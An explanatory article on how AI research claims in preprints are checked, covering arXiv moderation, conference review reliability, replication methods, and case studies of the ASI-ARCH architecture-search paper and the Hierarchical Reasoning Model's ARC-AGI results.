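# How researchers scrutinise AI breakthrough claims made in preprints

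## What checks a preprint passes and what informal critique adds

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, formal peer review, in which researchers chosen by a journal or conference assess the work. Most new results in artificial intelligence (AI) first appear as preprints, usually on arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. arXiv now holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Peer review, if it happens, comes months later.

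In the meantime, other researchers assess the claims in public. They write blog posts and forum comments, rerun the code, and post papers in reply. No journal or conference appoints them, so "informal critique" is a fair name for their work. Claims examined this way include those about a chip-design method that Google first posted in 2020 and those in the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. The official checks leave a good deal undone, and how much informal critique adds depends on those gaps.

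### Moderation on arXiv

arXiv does screen submissions. Its moderators are volunteers who know the subject, and they look at whether a paper is in the right category and would plausibly interest professional researchers. arXiv tells them in *Volunteer Moderators*, its description of the job, that they "are not referees" and that a typical day may mean 10 papers in about 10 minutes. If a paper looks fine, the moderator does nothing and it goes online. A minute is long enough to spot a theory of everything that ignores all earlier physics. It is nowhere near long enough to check a proof or to ask whether an experiment compared like with like, and nobody expects moderators to do that.

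Ginsparg called arXiv's screening "the one-look approximation to peer review" in an article that Scientific American ran around the start of 2022. At that time, arXiv rejected about 2% of submissions and put about 6% on hold, which could add days or weeks. The rest typically appeared within a day, while journal authors often waited half a year or more.

A single look at a paper worked tolerably well as a check while bad papers tended to look bad. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made bad papers less likely to look bad. Ginsparg told Singh (2025), who studies how AI changes scientific work, about submissions whose abstracts and individual paragraphs read sensibly, but whose flaws showed only when someone tried to follow the logic. He said rejections had risen sharply since 2023, mostly because of new submitters rather than changes in what earlier contributors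 did.

Then there is the volume. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counted 20,569 submissions to arXiv in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, with almost 9,000 support tickets in the latter month alone. In September 2016 the figure was 9,869. arXiv's AI category grew faster still, more than sixfold in the last two years, according to Avasthi (2026). arXiv has responded with a run of new rules:

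- On 31 October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers (surveys of a field, and papers arguing for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Many of the surveys coming in were little more than annotated bibliographies, The Decoder reported.
- Since 21 January 2026 first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, as Jones (2026) reported. An academic email address used to be enough.
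- Since 11 February 2026 every paper has needed a full English version, a change that drew what arXiv's administrators told Physics Today (2026) was record opposition from scientists.
- In May 2026 came the one-year ban for authors of obviously machine-written work, which 404 Media reported at the time. The evidence has to be glaring: citations of papers that do not exist, say, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Authors who return may have to get their work through peer review first, a condition that typically lapses after three papers, arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026).
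- On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped every submitter at two new papers a calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap in a press statement, saying that a small share of authors were using up moderators' time and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault, 2026). Avasthi objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the hours that volunteers have free. Submissions still reached another record, 42,152, in October, the cap's first month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The ban also faces a problem of scale. Zhenyue Zhao and others, including Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers that four preprint servers posted in 2025, and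 the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson doubted that punishment could work at that volume (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*).

All of these rules are meant to limit quantity and catch visible carelessness. A tidy paper with real references can follow them all and still contain an unfair comparison and an inflated headline number.

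### Conference review and how consistent it is

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, the largest general ones being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit papers by a deadline, with their names removed. Several reviewers read and score each paper, the authors write a rebuttal, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the discussion and recommends a decision. The process takes around four months, and reviewers have a few weeks of that to do their part. ICLR runs it publicly on the website OpenReview, which publishes the conference's submissions and reviews, along with comments from other researchers.

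ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026). The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of all submissions and 39% of the 13,763 that received a decision; authors had withdrawn about 5,000 others. Organisers ran software over the reference lists, had people check whatever it flagged, and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references. They also told area chairs which reviews two separate detectors had marked as wholly machine-written.

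Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a security hole in OpenReview and released the names of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values and assigned each paper to a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR later found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the procedure, but it is little evidence that the right papers were accepted.

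Other venues are under the same strain. Jessica Hullman's June 2026 blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, relays reports that the latest submission cycle of ACL, the main conference on language processing, drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to get 500 submissions in about 60 days and now gets that many in 19. Reviewers are unpaid volunteers, or authors who must review for the conference to have their own work considered. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, who call for a conference track devoted to refutations in *Position* (2025), say that in their experience finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than a review period allows.

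NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided their reviewers into two independent committees and sent a random tenth of the submissions to both. The committees reached decisions on 166 papers and disagreed on 43, or 26%. Both accepted 22 papers, one accepted another 22 that the other rejected, and the other accepted another 21. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so the actual result was closer to chance than to full agreement.

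Cortes and Lawrence returned to the data in 2021 and attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also found that scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They took this to mean that the process had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment when the conference was more than five times as large, again giving a random tenth of submissions, nearly 900 papers, to two committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and about half of the conference's accepted papers would have changed if it had run its review again. The process had not become noticeably more arbitrary as the conference grew, but the organisers' analysis indicated that it would if the conference became more selective.

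These experiments measure how often committees agree, not how often they are right. Two committees can both be misled by the same table, and conference reviewers seldom run a submission's code. Acceptance is therefore decent evidence that a paper is not hopeless, but weak evidence that its main claim is right.

### Results in use before anyone reviews them

Researchers do not wait for peer review. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted its preprint on R1, a model it had trained through trial and reward to reason at length before answering. Within days several groups were trying to reproduce the results, and dozens of follow-up preprints appeared in the months after. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, about eight months too late for anyone who had to decide in January whether to build on the work.

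Some influential papers never go to reviewers, because companies often describe their models in technical reports that they do not intend for any journal or conference. Informal critique is the only outside scrutiny these papers get. Alibaba's December 2024 report on Qwen2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, had over 11,000 citations on Google Scholar by 2026. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models is another example.

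### Terms that critics use

Most AI papers support their claims with scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. The same few terms recur in arguments about whether a score means what the authors think it means.

- A baseline is the existing method or untrained model with which a paper compares its new result. If a new translation system scores 41 and the best existing one scores 39 on the same sentences, the 39 is the baseline.
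- An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. If a program scores 70% with its new memory component and 69% without it, the component is worth one point.
- A held-out test set consists of tasks that the system's developers never get to see, so that a good score cannot come from fitting to them. A contest organiser might keep 100 puzzles on a private computer and run every entry there.
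- Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model may "solve" an old competition problem because its training data included a web page with the solution.

Replication is an attempt by other people to obtain a reported result again, using either the original code or a new implementation.

### Warning signs and the first screening

Critique usually begins with someone skimming the paper for warning signs, features that lower a reader's confidence before anyone has re-run the experiments. Any researcher who knows the area can do this, and the first comments often appear on social media or a forum the day the paper comes out.

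Critics usually start with the baseline, the existing method that a new one is compared with, because a weak baseline makes any new method look good. The baseline may be out of date, or the researchers may have spent weeks tuning their own method and no time tuning the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case from 2024, when researchers reported that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, beat the standard one. The researcher Keller Jordan then found that they had not tuned the standard optimiser properly. If a paper reports a score of 80% with no baseline at all, readers cannot tell whether the new method did anything, because the old method or the untrained model might also score 80%.

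Code is absent when researchers have not released the program behind their results, or have released only part of it. There are innocent reasons for this, above all commercial secrecy, and the result may still be sound, but outsiders have to take the numbers on trust. Missing code matters more when the algorithm description is also incomplete, meaning that a competent programmer could not rebuild the method from it. For instance, a paper might mention a filtering step without giving the rule it uses. Either code or a full description can make up for the lack of the other, but critics can test little in a paper that has neither.

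Omitted citations cast doubt on a result's novelty rather than its truth. One of the outstanding papers at ICML 2023 presented a way to train models without setting the learning rate (the size of each training step) by hand. Francesco Orabona, who works on the same problem, argued that the core idea was eight years old and that stronger guarantees for similar algorithms already existed.

Finally, a claim can go further than its evidence even when the experiment is sound. Testing one small model on two puzzles, for example, does not establish a general advance in reasoning. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, promoted the view that future generative models will degrade badly as they learn from the output of earlier ones. Critics replied that the experiments had trained each new model only on its predecessor's output. When the critics mixed real data back in, they saw little or no degradation.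 Co-authors of the Schaeffer paper are among the critics both here and in the previous example (Orabona is one), so both accounts come from one side of the dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they report is anecdotal.

Screening can produce a list of things to look into. Hullman separates checks of basic integrity, such as looking for fake citations or missing data, from attempts to judge scientific quality by detectable features of a paper. The integrity checks are fairly uncontroversial. But she argues that no small, stable set of signals identifies good science, and that once a venue starts to demand particular signals, authors put their effort into displaying them. She is writing about automated review, but the point also applies to a reader with a mental checklist. Fluent prose, for example, is no longer the useful sign it once was. How often warning signs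 precede a failure is an empirical question that skimming papers can't answer.

### Close reading and earlier literature

The next step is a close reading of the text, which takes hours or days. Readers work through the derivations, compare the tables with the prose, and read the appendix. Specialists in the subfield do most of this, and they can sometimes settle a question with only pen and paper.

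A formula in a well-known OpenAI paper of 2020 on summarising text is a good example. The paper used "best-of-n" sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the highest-scoring one. Its authors gave an exact expression for how far this moves the model's output away from its ordinary behaviour, in terms of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions:

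KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later researchers showed that the right-hand side of the formula is only an upper limit, and often a loose one, so the "=" should have been "≤". By then other studies had used the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked how the correct calculation would affect those studies' results. In another case, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers read the proof in a paper that had won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2022, which offered a way to train models while protecting the privacy of the training data. They found that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion, so the proof established nothing.

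Close reading works best for checking mathematics and finding internal contradictions. It cannot verify that the authors obtained the scores they report, because a consistent table can still contain wrong numbers.

Comparing a preprint with earlier literature takes a different kind of knowledge, often held by whoever wrote the earlier work. That person is well placed to notice the overlap but also has something to gain from pointing it out. The comparison can establish which work came first and whether the preprint describes competing work fairly. It does not show that the preprint's method fails, since an idea published years earlier may still work very well.

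### Running the work again

Only experiments can test an experimental claim directly. In the simplest case, a critic downloads the paper's code and data and checks whether running them reproduces the reported results. Students and independent programmers often do this, and for a small model it may take only days. Re-running the code catches scores that nobody can reproduce and, occasionally, a simple bug. It misses faults already in the code or data. For example, if the training data contain the test answers, the re-run will score just as high as the original.

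Re-implementation, in which critics write their own code from the description of the method, is slower but gives stronger evidence when it succeeds, since independent code is unlikely to contain the same mistake. If it fails, the claim may be false, or the critics may have missed a setting that the authors never mentioned. Authors usually suggest the second explanation. That defence was hard to make for Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, because the paper's second author later said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible. The paper still has close to 14,000 citations.

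Critics generally learn most by changing something, such as tuning the baseline properly, running an omitted ablation, or trying the system on new test questions. Papers in *Nature* and at NeurIPS had reported that artificial networks trained to keep track of their own position developed activity patterns like those of navigation cells in mammalian brains. Rylan Schaeffer and co-workers examined the set-up piece by piece and concluded that the researchers' design choices, rather than the task, had in effect produced the patterns. Simply re-running the experiments would not have revealed this, because the original results were repeatable and the error was in the explanation.

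Testing a model on held-out tasks is the best way to check for suspected contamination, but it works only if someone has kept such tasks back, and the result applies only to that benchmark. Most outsiders also can't match a large company's computing budget, so they test smaller versions, and the authors can then reply that the effect appears only at full size.

### Reply, revision and withdrawal

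Critics publish their findings in social media threads, blog posts, OpenReview comments or preprints of their own. A critic's preprint gets the same single check from a moderator as the paper it criticises. A few venues, including the Machine Learning Reproducibility Conference, formally review such work. For most critiques, no independent expert decides who is right, which is one of several weaknesses of public comment as a way to correct errors.

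Only a preprint's authors can say which settings they used or what was in the training data, and a pointed public question sometimes gets them to say it. In response, they may release the code, concede a point, or show that the critic made the mistake.

Authors who accept a criticism can post a new version on arXiv, where the old one stays readable, or mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv withdraws papers that violate its policies but does not referee scientific disputes, and the big conferences cannot make authors retract an accepted paper, so correction is mostly up to the authors. A revised version that drops or narrows a claim is about as clear an outcome as informal critique produces. Authors who change nothing may have good grounds or may have moved on to another project, and readers cannot tell which from the preprint.

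## A paper judged mainly by its own text: the "AlphaGo moment" claim of 2025

In July 2025 Liu, Nan and colleagues announced in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* that their AI system, ASI-ARCH, had designed 106 neural-network architectures better than the best human designs of their kind. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and the title refers to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly through a famous 37th move that no human expert had expected. Readers started arguing about the wording at once but said much less about the experiments, although the paper contains enough numbers for a fairly detailed check.

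### How ASI-ARCH worked

A neural network's architecture specifies which calculations it performs on its input and in what order. Most language models use the transformer architecture, in which attention compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work, usually with some loss of quality. ASI-ARCH started from one human design of this type, DeltaNet. The paper also compares the results with two stronger human designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2.

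The search was a loop of language-model agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. In each round, the system picked one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and four others from the top 50 as examples. A "Researcher" agent read summaries of these, proposed a change and wrote the code. Automatic checks rejected near-duplicates and code that let the network see the words it was supposed to predict. An "Engineer" agent then trained the network and repaired the code if it crashed. An "Analyst" agent compared the result with the parent and sibling designs and wrote notes for later rounds, drawing on lessons extracted from nearly 100 human-written papers.

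Each design received a fitness score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

Δloss is the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts its training text (lower is better). Δbenchmark is the improvement in benchmark score, and σ is an S-shaped function that limits the effect of any one large gain. The last term is a mark from another language model for qualities such as novelty and correctness. Its instructions rate DeltaNet 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet 10. Liu and colleagues added this judge because they feared that a search guided only by numbers would favour designs that gamed them. A persuasive description could also mislead the judge, but the judge's marks affected only the search and the ranking. The losses and scores in the results tables come from training runs.

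The work had three stages and used about 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), split evenly between the first two.

| Stage | Parameters per model | Training text | Models trained | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 400 | 106 |
| Final comparison | 340 million | 15 billion tokens | 5 | – |

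To pass the first stage, a design had to beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The paper has no formal definition of "state of the art" for the second stage. However, the hundred or so winning designs in its main table all beat Gated DeltaNet on both measures, with benchmark margins of 0.27 to 2.48 points.

In the final comparison, the five chosen AI designs averaged between 48.18% and 48.51% over eight tasks. Among the human designs, Mamba2 averaged 47.84%, Gated DeltaNet 47.32% and DeltaNet 46.54%. The best AI design was 0.67 percentage points ahead of the best human one, a respectable but smaller advance than the paper's title implies.

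### Objections to tone and objections to evidence

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues describe a system that "shatters" the limit human thinking sets on AI research, and they announce the first scaling law for scientific discovery. In a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Jimmc414 thought the paper could be very big if others could reproduce it. One commenter replied that if this were a breakthrough on AlphaGo's level, somebody else would have made the comparison. Another called the self-praise a big red flag and said the abstract seemed to supply journalists with their headlines. Elsewhere, readers guessed that ChatGPT had written much of the text.

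These are all objections to tone, and a different title would not change the 0.67 points. None of these commenters had evidence that Liu and colleagues had cut corners in their experiments, though it's reasonable to suspect this of people who exaggerate in an abstract.

Other readers asked about the evidence, and some suspected that the winning designs had won by chance. In Jimmc414's thread, one person asked whether thousands of rounds guided by benchmark scores would overfit the benchmarks, and another asked whether the best small designs would still be the best at large sizes. A third wanted to wait for replication but wasn't surprised that the approach might work, since every experiment runs on a computer and a language model can try things quickly. Someone also submitted a longer critique, *A Breif [sic] Look Into An Automated Architecture*, to LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety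 researchers, but the moderators rejected it under their rule on machine-written text.

Some of the paper's grand language can be tested against its own contents. The "scaling law" is a graph of the cumulative number of state-of-the-art designs against computing hours, and the line is close to straight. Any process with a constant success rate, such as tossing a coin and counting the heads, produces a straight line, so the graph's shape does not by itself establish a law. If the system had been getting better at research as it went along, the line should have curved upwards.

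The abstract also claims "previously unknown pathways" for design. But the researchers had a language model trace the origin of each design idea, and it classed 6.6% of the ideas in the winning designs as original, against 10.4% in the others. It traced the rest to human papers or the system's earlier experiments. The winning designs mostly add gates and convolutions, both standard parts, to DeltaNet.

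Liu and colleagues also claim to be first, but Cheng, Clark and Richardson had described a similar system, Genesys, a month earlier in *Language Modeling by Language Models*. Liu and colleagues cite that work, but in their introduction they group it with older search methods that could only rearrange predetermined building blocks, though Genesys has language models write new code in what Cheng and colleagues call an unbounded design space. Careful readers could have found this discrepancy in an afternoon, and pointing it out is more useful than complaining about the title.

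### Picking winners from many noisy runs

Luck can affect a model's score because the computer sets the network's starting values at random before training and usually shuffles the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so the same architecture trained with two different seeds will get slightly different scores. Liu and colleagues report one result per model, with no repeats under other seeds and no error bars.

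If all 1,773 designs were exactly as good as DeltaNet, and chance was as likely to improve a result as to worsen it, about half of them (some 886) would still beat DeltaNet. If the noise were also normally distributed, the best result would look excellent, at about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on average.

How much is that in points? At the exploration stage the researchers used only 500 questions from each benchmark, and their test score averages seven benchmarks. For a model that gets about 37% of 3,500 questions right, the standard deviation from the choice of questions alone is

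√(0.37 × 0.63 / 3,500) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

Chance in the choice of questions affects comparisons less if every model got the same ones, since a hard batch lowers all their scores. The luckiest of 1,773 equally good designs would score about 2.8 points above the average, before any variation between seeds. The top small-scale score in the main table is 4.5 points above DeltaNet's, which is more than 2.8, but DeltaNet's score is itself a single noisy number.

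The share of designs that beat DeltaNet is more informative, because 76% did so on both measures, when luck alone should have produced at most half. Either the designs were better on average, or the single DeltaNet run was unusually poor, which would have made every design look better by comparison. Ten more DeltaNet runs would have done much to show which. At the paper's average of under six GPU hours per small model, they would have taken fewer than 60 of the 20,000 hours.

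The differences in training loss, though, probably weren't due to the random seed. Loss is a steadier measure than a benchmark score, since each training step here covered about half a million tokens. At the small model size, many winning architectures had losses 0.1 to 0.25 lower than Gated DeltaNet's, while Gated DeltaNet's loss was only 0.007 lower than DeltaNet's.

The winning designs could have outperformed DeltaNet because of better design or because of larger size. Liu and colleagues give the size of the scaled-up DeltaNet baseline as 340 million parameters in most places and 400 million in one, but most of the designs they explored had 400 to 600 million. They point out that this range stayed stable during the search, which shows that the system did not keep adding parameters, but the winners could still have been larger than the baseline. They filtered out designs with excessive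 parameter counts before the second stage, but their results tables have no column for size.

The second stage is a check on luck, because a lucky seed at 20 million parameters does not carry over to a new training run at 340 million. Still, 106 winners out of 400 is unimpressive. If all 400 had been exactly as good as Gated DeltaNet, and loss and test score had varied independently, about 100 would have beaten it on both by chance. The size of the gains is better evidence than the count, since winners typically led by more than a point.

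At least one winner, SpectralContextMixer, should have been eliminated in the first stage under the stated rule. Its small-scale loss was 5.15, compared with 4.57 for DeltaNet, and its test score was also slightly lower.

The main table also offers evidence on whether results from small models predict results from large ones. The ten listed designs with the highest test scores at 20 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 1.35 points at 340 million. The ten with the lowest scores at 20 million beat it by 1.26. Among the listed designs, the early test score barely predicted which would do best later. The table omits the designs that failed, and including them might reveal a stronger relation. The largest lead in loss also shrank, from 0.26 at the small size to 0.08 at the larger one. These results are not encouraging for using the designs in a model a thousand times bigger.

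The strongest evidence against pure luck is that all five AI designs finished above all three human ones in the final comparison. If the eight had been equally good and their scores independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 56. The AI designs also did better on WikiText, a text-prediction test that the researchers do not list among the benchmarks used in the search. Their perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) was 26.4 to 26.8, against 27.1 for Mamba2. This reduces the concern about overfitting but doesn't remove it, because the benchmark average still covers tasks that had guided the search.

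The finalists were probably a little better than the baselines at this size, so the "random variation" theory looks too harsh, though extra parameters may be part of the reason. But nobody can say whether the finalists are worth using, because Liu and colleagues did not compare speeds, which they say would have required hand-optimised code for each design. Speed is the main reason to use linear attention, so a slightly more accurate design that runs much slower would be worse overall.

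### What open code did for the claim

Liu and colleagues released the search system, the winning architectures and records of the agents' reasoning. This counts in their favour, since people who invent results rarely invite others to run their code. It also meant that others could reduce the main uncertainties with modest computing resources. One second-stage training run takes about 25 GPU hours by the paper's own averages, so a university group could have trained Gated DeltaNet and a few of the winners with several seeds each. Repeating the final comparison would have taken more computing, because each of those runs used fifteen times as much text.

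No outside group appears to have published even an inexpensive replication, whereas outsiders re-ran the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another viral claim of that summer, in detail. This is probably because few people would spend a week testing a gain of less than one point in a small model of unknown speed, and because the title had already persuaded many readers that there was nothing to find. The code therefore raised the claim's credibility only slightly.

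### Later work on the same idea

Genesys, a system that did much the same thing as ASI-ARCH, was already public in July 2025, and NeurIPS later accepted the paper. Even then, it was a mistake, though an easy one, to extend doubts about ASI-ARCH to the whole approach. In the Genesys paper, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,062 machine-made designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, training fewer designs at each larger size. They also ran ablations, which Liu and colleagues left for future work in the ASI-ARCH paper. They mainly claimed that their best designs were "highly competitive" with known ones and outperformed GPT-2, Mamba2 and others on six of nine common benchmarks. The Genesys paper is easier to believe than the ASI-ARCH paper, largely because it has ablations and claims less.

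In March 2026, some of the ASI-ARCH team presented a broader system in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which also works on training data and learning algorithms. The paper includes the architecture search, with the same 1,773 rounds and 1,350 candidates, but the number of winning designs is now 105. The best design leads DeltaNet by 0.97 points, whereas the averages in the 2025 paper imply a lead of 1.97, so the two papers presumably average over different tests or runs. More than half of the 2025 lead came from one set of yes/no questions on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. Xu and colleagues describe their system as "a promising step" and report ablations of it. They still claim that it is the first to cover data, architectures and algorithms in one system.

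A different team has since applied the approach to larger models. In May 2026, in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues gave 11 agents 24 hours to explore designs with a few million parameters, then scaled up the most promising. The search produced 14 architectures that, when trained at 1 billion parameters, consistently beat Llama 3.2, a widely used human design from Meta. The two best improved accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8%. In a second project, the agents wrote new attention mechanisms that came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two long-text tests. One agent also beat the best published result for training a model in a fixed time.

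Agents can evidently design competitive architectures, as the more patient commenters of 2025 had thought possible. But the designs that Pepe and colleagues tested at 1 billion parameters were their own, so their success is weak evidence that PathGateFusionNet, the top ASI-ARCH design, would still be ahead at that size.

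## A small model re-tested by outsiders: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small, brain-inspired neural network. It has 27 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's R1. Its developers, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, announced it in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM solved about 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark meant to test reasoning, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

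Posts about the paper drew more than 4 million views on X. In August, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published a re-test, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). Its team ran HRM on hidden tasks and then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. HRM kept most of its score, but the brain-inspired part of the design contributed little to it.

### The benchmark and the headline numbers

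The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the benchmark in 2019. Each task has two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance "fill each closed shape with red". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Because the rules differ from task to task, a system can't get far by learning a few of them well. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, has more tasks that combine several steps or rules.

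ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, and a semi-private set that ARC Prize keeps offline and uses to check claims. Wang and colleagues tested HRM on the public evaluation tasks and reported a score of 40.3%, which ARC Prize gives as 41%.

They also stressed that HRM needed only about 1,000 training examples. For ARC-AGI-1, they started with 960 tasks but made about 1,000 altered copies of each, so the model trained on nearly a million variants. In their introduction, they credit HRM with near-perfect accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 1,000 examples, but the model that achieved this was trained on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, accuracy was 55%. An attentive reader could have noticed the Sudoku discrepancy without running anything, though it doesn't affect the ARC score.

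### How HRM produces an answer

HRM contains two modules, each a four-layer transformer. Each module keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that stores its intermediate results. If x is the encoded puzzle, z_L the state of the fast "low-level" module and z_H the state of the slow "high-level" one, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every few steps

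In the published experiments, each cycle runs the fast module twice and the slow module once, and the model completes two cycles. Wang and colleagues compare the slow module to abstract planning and the fast one to detailed calculation. They also compare the two modules to slow and fast rhythms in the brain.

After the second cycle, HRM outputs a complete answer grid. It can then run again from its latest hidden states, for up to 16 passes in total. ARC Prize calls this repetition the outer loop. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the model's weights after every pass, so the model learns to improve on the results of earlier passes. A learned signal can end the loop early. With all 16 passes, a puzzle goes through 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of computation, although the two modules have only eight layers between them.

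To save memory, the training procedure works back through only the last update of each module in a pass. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem that applies when the hidden states have reached a fixed point, where further updates would not change them.

The researchers create the altered copies through task augmentation, which means rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring each task to change its appearance but not its rule. At test time, HRM produces an answer for each of 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle. The program then reverses the alterations in those answers and submits the two most common results as its two attempts.

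When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives the input grid and a puzzle identifier, but none of the example pairs. Anything it has learned about the rule must therefore come from earlier training on pairs with the same identifier. Every altered version of every task has its own identifier, which the program looks up in a large table of learned vectors, called an embedding.

For this reason, the training data have to include the example pairs of the evaluation tasks. This is fair because the benchmark gives these pairs to every solver and HRM never receives the test answers during training. The drawback is that a new task requires new training.

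### The score on hidden tasks

On 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, HRM scored 32%. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize called the score impressive for such a small model, though not state of the art.

The ARC Prize team did not think the fall from 41% to 32% was a sign of overfitting, in which developers adjust a system until it suits the public tasks. Nobody had matched the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 for difficulty, so some difference was likely anyway, though nine points was on the high side of normal. An overfitted model could have dropped to 10% or less.

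The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. If HRM's true success rate were 40.3%, the standard deviation of its score on 100 randomly chosen tasks would be

√(0.403 × 0.597 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

A score of 32% is then about 1.7 standard deviations low, which is unlucky but not remarkable. HRM can only handle identifiers from its training data, so it had to train afresh on the hidden tasks' example pairs. The developers could not have stored solutions to those tasks in the weights beforehand. They could only have tuned the method too closely to the public set, and the 32% score shows that any such overfitting was not disastrous.

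On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or two or three tasks out of 120. Wang and colleagues had reported 5% on the public tasks. ARC Prize had matched the two sets for difficulty, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the drop, but with so few solved tasks it could still be chance. The ARC Prize team did not consider 2% meaningful progress. In *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the independent programmer jyesawtellrickson reproduced the model and also found its performance fragile, especially on ARC-AGI-2.

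### What each part contributed

Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Ndea, which Chollet co-founded, led the ablations. His team first replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two performed equally well with a single pass through the outer loop. HRM did better with more passes, but the gap narrowed again as the number of passes rose further. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) later gave the two scores as 35.7% for the transformer and 39.0% for HRM.

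Even this small gap may exaggerate the value of the hierarchy, because HRM uses more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, as ARC Prize acknowledged, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. But changing the number of fast or slow steps from two made HRM worse, so the developers had chosen those settings well.

The outer loop mattered far more. Running two passes instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and running eight doubled the one-pass score. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports a full improvement from 19% to 39%. Using the learned stopping signal instead of always running 16 passes changed the score by only a few points.

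Most of the benefit of HRM's repeated passes arises during training. A model that ARC Prize trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. Training the model to refine its answers had improved even its first answer. Extra passes at test time added much less, which agrees with the original paper's remark that additional computation brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI.

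The next experiment tested how much HRM learned from other tasks. The original training data consisted of the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from a related benchmark called ConceptARC, and the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. When trained only on the evaluation tasks' example pairs, HRM still scored 31%. The ARC Prize team concluded that most of its performance came from training on the tasks it had to solve, as in a method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that trains a fresh network on each puzzle.

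This conclusion may be a little too strong, because HRM could still learn from one evaluation task how to solve another. A stricter test would have been to train a separate model for each task, but the team did not have time to run it. They guessed that the result would be close to the 21% that Liao and Gu had achieved. If that guess is right, learning across tasks accounts for about 20 of HRM's 41 points.

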